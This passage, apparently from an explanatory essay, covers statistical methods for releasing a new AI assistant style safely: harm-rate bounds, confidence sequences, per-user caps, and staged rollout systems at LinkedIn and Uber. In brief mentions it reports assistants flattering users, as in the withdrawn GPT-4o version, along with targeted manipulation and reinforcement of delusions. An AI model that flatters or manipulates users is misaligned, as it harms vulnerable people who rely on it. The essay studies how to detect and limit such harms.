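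When the formula measures harm instead of reward, the same error makes an untried reply look harmless, however dangerous it is. Off-policy evaluation therefore can't show that a new kind of reply is safe.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle untried replies. The operator can forbid them, predict their rewards from those of similar replies, or allow only policies that rarely use them. They found the last option particularly effective, which is a reason to change an assistant's behaviour in small steps.

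Importance weights are also unreliable for long replies. A language model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for each piece. If the new model's probabilities are 1% higher than the old model's for each of 500 pieces, the weight is about 145. If they are 1% lower, it is about 0.007. A few records can then largely determine the estimate.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses similarity of meaning instead. An automatic judge scores the new model's replies, and the method corrects those scores using the judge's errors on old replies that people have rated. Old replies closer in meaning to the new ones count for more. In the paper's experiments, this was consistently more accurate than the other methods tested. But two replies about a medicine can be very similar in meaning and differ in the dose, so the correction could miss a dangerous error. *Autoregressive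 Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) learns a simulator from the records and runs the new agent inside it. This avoids the weights, but the simulator's predictions are still guesses when the agent takes an action that the records don't contain.

Comparisons between models can also be biased if users choose the model themselves. For example, programmers might save their hardest tasks for one model, which would make it look worse than it is. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small randomized experiment can correct this bias when the operator can also rerun each model on stored requests. The experiment shows how users judge different replies, and the reruns show which replies each model would give. Their proof covers only single exchanges, and only replies of a kind that could have appeared in the experiment.

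### What a run without harm can show

At some point, people have to use the new style. Suppose each use independently causes a severe harm with probability p. The chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

If n uses cause no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 harmless uses, the bound is one in 1,000. This is a weak guarantee for a product with a million conversations a day, which could still cause 1,000 severe harms daily.

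The operator can lower the bound by letting each stage risk one expected harm at the current bound. After 3,000 harmless tests, the first stage can include 1,000 conversations. If none of them causes harm, the total is 4,000, the bound is 3/4,000, and the next stage can include 1,333. The harmless total grows by a third at each stage:

| Stage | Conversations in the stage | Harmless total afterwards | Upper bound on the harm rate |
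|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,333 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 9,500 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 8 | 7,500 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 12 | 23,700 | 94,700 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 16 | 74,800 | 299,300 | 1 in 99,800 |

It takes about 16 stages to reach a bound of one in 100,000. But if the release ends after the first stage in which anyone is harmed, the expected number of harms is at most about 1.7, for any true rate up to one in 1,000. A dangerous style will probably fail early, when the stages are small, while a safe one is likely to reach the later stages.

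Larger stages are faster but riskier. If each stage risks three expected harms, the harmless total doubles with each stage and the plan needs only seven stages, but the expected number of harms can be as high as 3.3. The operator can also lose a good style by bad luck, since a style that harms one user in a million has about a one-in-four chance of causing a harm during the 16 stages.

### When the bound is wrong

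The calculation assumes that the tests represent live use. Suppose 0.5% of users are teenagers in distress. If no testers belong to this group, the 3,000 tests provide no evidence about it. Even if the tests match live use exactly, only 15 involve such a teenager, and the upper bound for the group is 18%.

The tests must also be independent. If 100 people each run 30 tests, the operator has 3,000 results but has learned about only 100 people. A harm that depends on the person, such as reinforcing a delusion, could affect up to 3% of users without appearing in the results.

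Finally, the bound on the harm rate depends on how many harms are noticed. If reviewers catch only one harm in ten, a run of n tests with no detected harm gives a bound of 30/n, which is one in 100 after 3,000 tests. Slow harms also go unnoticed at first. If a harm takes a week to appear and the operator starts a new stage every day, eight stages will have begun by the time the first stage's harms appear. At a true rate of one in 1,000, those eight stages would cause about 27 harms, instead of the two or so expected when harms appear at once. The operator therefore has to give each stage's harms time to appear before starting the next stage, even if that makes the release take months.

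### Looking at the results more than once

An ordinary confidence bound stops being valid if the operator keeps checking the results. Medical trials have the same problem and plan their checks in advance, but *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) argues that this is usually impractical online, where companies watch their results all the time. An operator monitoring for harm also shouldn't have to wait for a scheduled check.

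A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a new range after every result, and with probability at least 95%, all the ranges contain the true value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that researchers can therefore watch the ranges as data arrive and stop whenever they like, and the guarantee will still hold. They construct the sequence by continuously testing every possible value and keeping those not yet rejected.

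For a harm rate, each test can be a series of bets. To test a rate p, the operator imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every trial at odds that would be fair if the true rate were p. If the true rate is p, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the betting continues. If the money reaches 20, the operator can reject p with 95% confidence.

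A gambler who always bets everything on "no harm" multiplies their money by 1/(1 − p) after each harmless trial and loses it all at the first harm. Multiplying the money by 20 takes about 3/p harmless trials, which matches the 3/n rule. The 3/n bound therefore holds no matter how often the results are checked, provided that the trials stop for good at the first harm.

An operator who might continue after a harm needs a more cautious gambler. One who bets as if the true rate were p/2 gains more slowly but loses only half the money when a harm occurs. After k harms in n trials, the bound is about (6 + 1.4k)/n:

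| Harms so far | Bound for one planned look | Bound valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 6.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 7.4/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 8.8/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 10.2/n |

With no harms, the corrected bound is twice as high, so reaching a bound of one in 100,000 takes about 600,000 harmless trials instead of 300,000. Without the correction, an operator could restart the count after each harm and eventually get 3,000 harmless trials in a row from a style that harms one user in 1,000. On average, this would take about 19,000 trials and harm 19 users. Similarly, if an operator tries 20 styles that each harm one user in 1,000, about one of them will get through 3,000 trials without a harm by luck.

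Confidence sequences also exist for ordinary measures such as success rates. Those in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) work at any sample size without assuming an exact distribution, and they narrow almost as fast as ordinary intervals. If a bandit chooses which users get which style, calculating a confidence sequence often requires further assumptions, such as a known limit on rewards. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) describes existing work on continuous monitoring of bandit experiments as rather limited. An operator can avoid this difficulty by assigning a fixed share of users at random within each stage.

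### A cap for each user

A harm budget limits total harm but not one person's share of the risk. If a trial includes 10% of conversations, someone who has 50 conversations a day will receive about 35 experimental replies in a week, while an occasional user may receive none.

The operator can cap the number of experimental replies each user receives by dividing the highest acceptable risk per person by the current bound on the harm rate. For example, if nobody should face an added risk of more than one in 1,000, each user can receive one experimental reply when the bound is one in 1,000 and ten when it is one in 10,000.

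A cap hides harms that build up with repeated use. Ten flattering replies may do nothing to someone who would be badly affected by a thousand. Testing for these harms means having some people use the new style for weeks, which is a good reason to recruit volunteers for it.

### Releasing in stages

Staged release is already common for ordinary software. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe the method LinkedIn developed when it was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. They define the risk of releasing a feature to a share q of users as

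risk = |δ| · r · q,

where δ is the relative change in some measure among the people the feature affects, and r is the share of users it affects. The release can expand as long as the risk stays below a tolerance that the company sets for each measure. Suppose a feature lowers a measure by 4% for the 20% of users who encounter it, and the tolerance is 0.1%. The risk is 0.08% at q = 10% and 0.2% at q = 25%, so the release can go to 10% but not to 25%.

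If r or q is below a set minimum, the formula uses the minimum instead, because a very bad feature is unacceptable even if it reaches few people. For example, if a feature halved the measure for one user in 1,000, its risk in a 1% release would be only 0.0005% without the minimums. If both minimums were 5%, the risk would be 0.125%, which is above the tolerance.

LinkedIn's system continuously tests whether the risk is acceptable and recommends the largest safe share of users from 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. In a replay of 484 past experiments, it recommended expanding 71% of them to half of users and stopped the rest. The median time to reach that level was 12 days, about 50% faster than in the original experiments.

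Some of the system's settings would be wrong where severe harm is possible. It allows up to a 20% chance of expanding a release that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back an acceptable one. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, it recommends expanding. Xu and colleagues justify the error rates on the grounds that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a few days of lower page views. An assistant's operator could reverse the two error rates and wait when the evidence of severe harm is unclear.

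LinkedIn's system also allows expansion when the risk looks acceptable on 80% of the important measures and isn't clearly excessive on any. Good results on clicks and revenue could therefore outweigh a doubtful result on the one measure of harm. This is why, in the table at the start of this section, severe harm alone can stop a release.

Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a similar system at Uber. One version chooses the size of the next stage so that the chance of losing more than C successes in total stays below R. If the estimated difference between the new and old versions is m and its uncertainty is s, the total number of people who can receive the new version is

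C / (z·s − m),

where z is 1.28 for R = 10%. Suppose 2,000 people have tried each version, about 60% of them successfully, and the operator is willing to lose 100 successes. If both versions did equally well, the next stage can include about 3,000 people. If the new version did one percentage point worse, it can include 1,350, and if it did one point better, 8,150.

In 200 simulated releases using real data from Uber, this version detected an artificial change, averaging 5%, in 99% of cases, after 44 hours on average. Releases on a fixed schedule took 52 to 58 hours. Losses exceeded C in 12% of cases, close to the intended 10%. But a 5% change is large, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature may have faults even if there is no alert. They also found that treating repeated visits by the same user as independent caused too many false alarms, so their system groups the data by user.

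LinkedIn's system has no budget shared by all the stages. Uber's has one, but it limits the chance of exceeding C at each stage separately, so the chance over the whole release can be higher than R. The method in *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) limits the overall chance. The operator sets a total budget and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it, then divides δ among the stages. For ten stages and δ = 5%, each stage can have about a 0.5% chance of exceeding what remains of the budget. If the early stages use little of the budget, the later ones can be larger.

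In 5,000 simulated releases, the chance of exceeding the budget was about 1.2% when the new feature's effect stayed the same. When the effect got worse at every stage, the method failed to control the risk, because it predicts each stage from the earlier ones. An assistant's effect could easily worsen like this, since people might enjoy a flattering style in the first week and come to depend on it by the tenth.

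Li and colleagues define cost as the new feature's total effect on the people who receive it, so gains can offset losses, as they can under a cumulative baseline limit. The method would therefore suit a frequent minor harm with its own budget. For rare severe harms, the operator can use the bounds from the previous sections.

### Stopping and comparing

When monitoring raises an alarm, the operator has to restore the old version quickly. At Uber, engineers can turn off a new feature for every user with a single setting. Replacing a whole model can be slower, and OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a stage includes 10% of a million daily conversations, a day's delay adds 100,000 exposures. The operator should count these towards the budget when deciding how large the stage can be.

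Stopping at the first harm makes sense only for harms that the old style almost never causes. Suppose the old style causes a severe harm in one conversation in 10,000 and the new one halves that rate. The new style would still cause about 15 harms during the 16 stages, and the operator would very probably abandon it even though it is safer. In this case the operator has to compare the two styles directly, and needs about 470,000 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

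A comparison group can reveal effects that appear after the release. LinkedIn sometimes keeps a small share of users, such as 5%, on the old version for more than a month. Xu and colleagues recommend this only when there is a clear reason to expect long-term effects to differ from short-term ones. There is such a reason for an assistant that people use for personal advice, because short A/B tests have missed harms. For a product with a million users, 5% is 50,000 people, enough to detect a doubling of a harm that affects 0.07% of users.

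But if the operator releases a new version every week, a group that stays on the old one for three months shows only the combined effect of a dozen updates. To find out which update caused the harm, the operator would need a separate comparison group for each major update. The comparison group also misses improvements, so it still needs urgent safety fixes, even if they make the comparison less exact.

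### Testers, simulated users and volunteers

Paid testers are the safest people to start with because they know the reply may be wrong and don't have to act on it. Experts can also recognize a dangerous reply before it has harmed anyone. If a test takes ten minutes, the first 3,000 take 500 hours, which a company can easily afford. Reaching a bound of one in 100,000 this way would take 50,000 hours. The main weakness is that testers are pretending, so someone paid to ask about loneliness won't become dependent on the assistant.

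Simulated users cost little to run and can't be hurt, so they are useful for finding faults, as when the experiments on gameable users described earlier revealed targeted manipulation. But Jackson and colleagues point out that it's much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, and any model of users introduces errors. A million simulated conversations without harm would bound the rate of harm at three in a million for simulated users, but the bound for real users could be very different. An operator should therefore treat a simulated harm as a warning but not count simulated successes towards the 3,000 harmless tests.

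Volunteers use the assistant for their own purposes and can agree to the risk. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase to some of its testing to get direct feedback before release. Volunteers could supply the conversations for the first eight stages of the plan, about 27,000 in total, which would lower the bound to one in 10,000 before anyone else took part. At 20 conversations each, this would require about 1,350 volunteers.

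People who volunteer to test software are probably more experienced and more sceptical than average, and the most vulnerable users may be missing. The bound from volunteers may therefore not apply to ordinary users, so later stages with ordinary users have to start small again. Recruiting vulnerable people would make the results more representative but would put the people most likely to be harmed at risk, so the operator would need to supervise them more closely than in an ordinary trial.

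### Who bears the risk and who benefits

In the 16-stage plan, the risk per conversation is up to one in 1,000 in the first stage and up to one in 75,000 in the last. Later users get the same improved assistant with much less risk. Choosing the first users at random is fairer than always using the same people, but it doesn't compensate anyone who is harmed.

The risk may also differ between users within a stage. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used the records of a deployed health-coaching assistant to compare policies. Using the assistant's tools heavily with everyone gave the highest average reward, but it harmed people who knew little about health and had high confidence in their ability to manage it, while helping people with a lot of knowledge and little confidence. The evidence is uncertain because the system hadn't recorded the probabilities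 of the assistant's choices, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. They recommend reporting results for each type of user separately. An operator could also set a harm budget for each group, but the bound for a small group takes much longer to improve.

The company that sets the budget also profits from the release. At LinkedIn, the people responsible for each measure usually choose its tolerance. The budget Li and colleagues describe limits harm to the business, but an assistant can harm its users while its business measures improve. As a safeguard, an independent group could set the harm budget and see the results first, as monitoring boards do in medicine.

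Exploring too little also harms people. Xu and colleagues explain that a small, slow test can do more damage than a large, quick one. If a feature lowers revenue by 1%, a test on 10% of users may not detect the drop even after two weeks, while a test on 50% of users can detect it in two days. The slow test loses 40% more revenue (10% × 14 days compared with 50% × 2 days).

Delay does more harm when the new version is safer. In the earlier example, the new style halves a harm that affects one conversation in 10,000. With a million conversations a day, each day of delay means about 50 avoidable harms, so a release in 16 weekly stages would allow up to 5,600. Splitting the traffic equally between the two styles could show which is safer in about a day. But if the new style doubled the harm instead, that day would cause about 50 extra harms, whereas a release that began with 1% of users would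 cause about one on its first day. The right speed therefore depends on how strong the evidence from testers and volunteers is before ordinary users take part.
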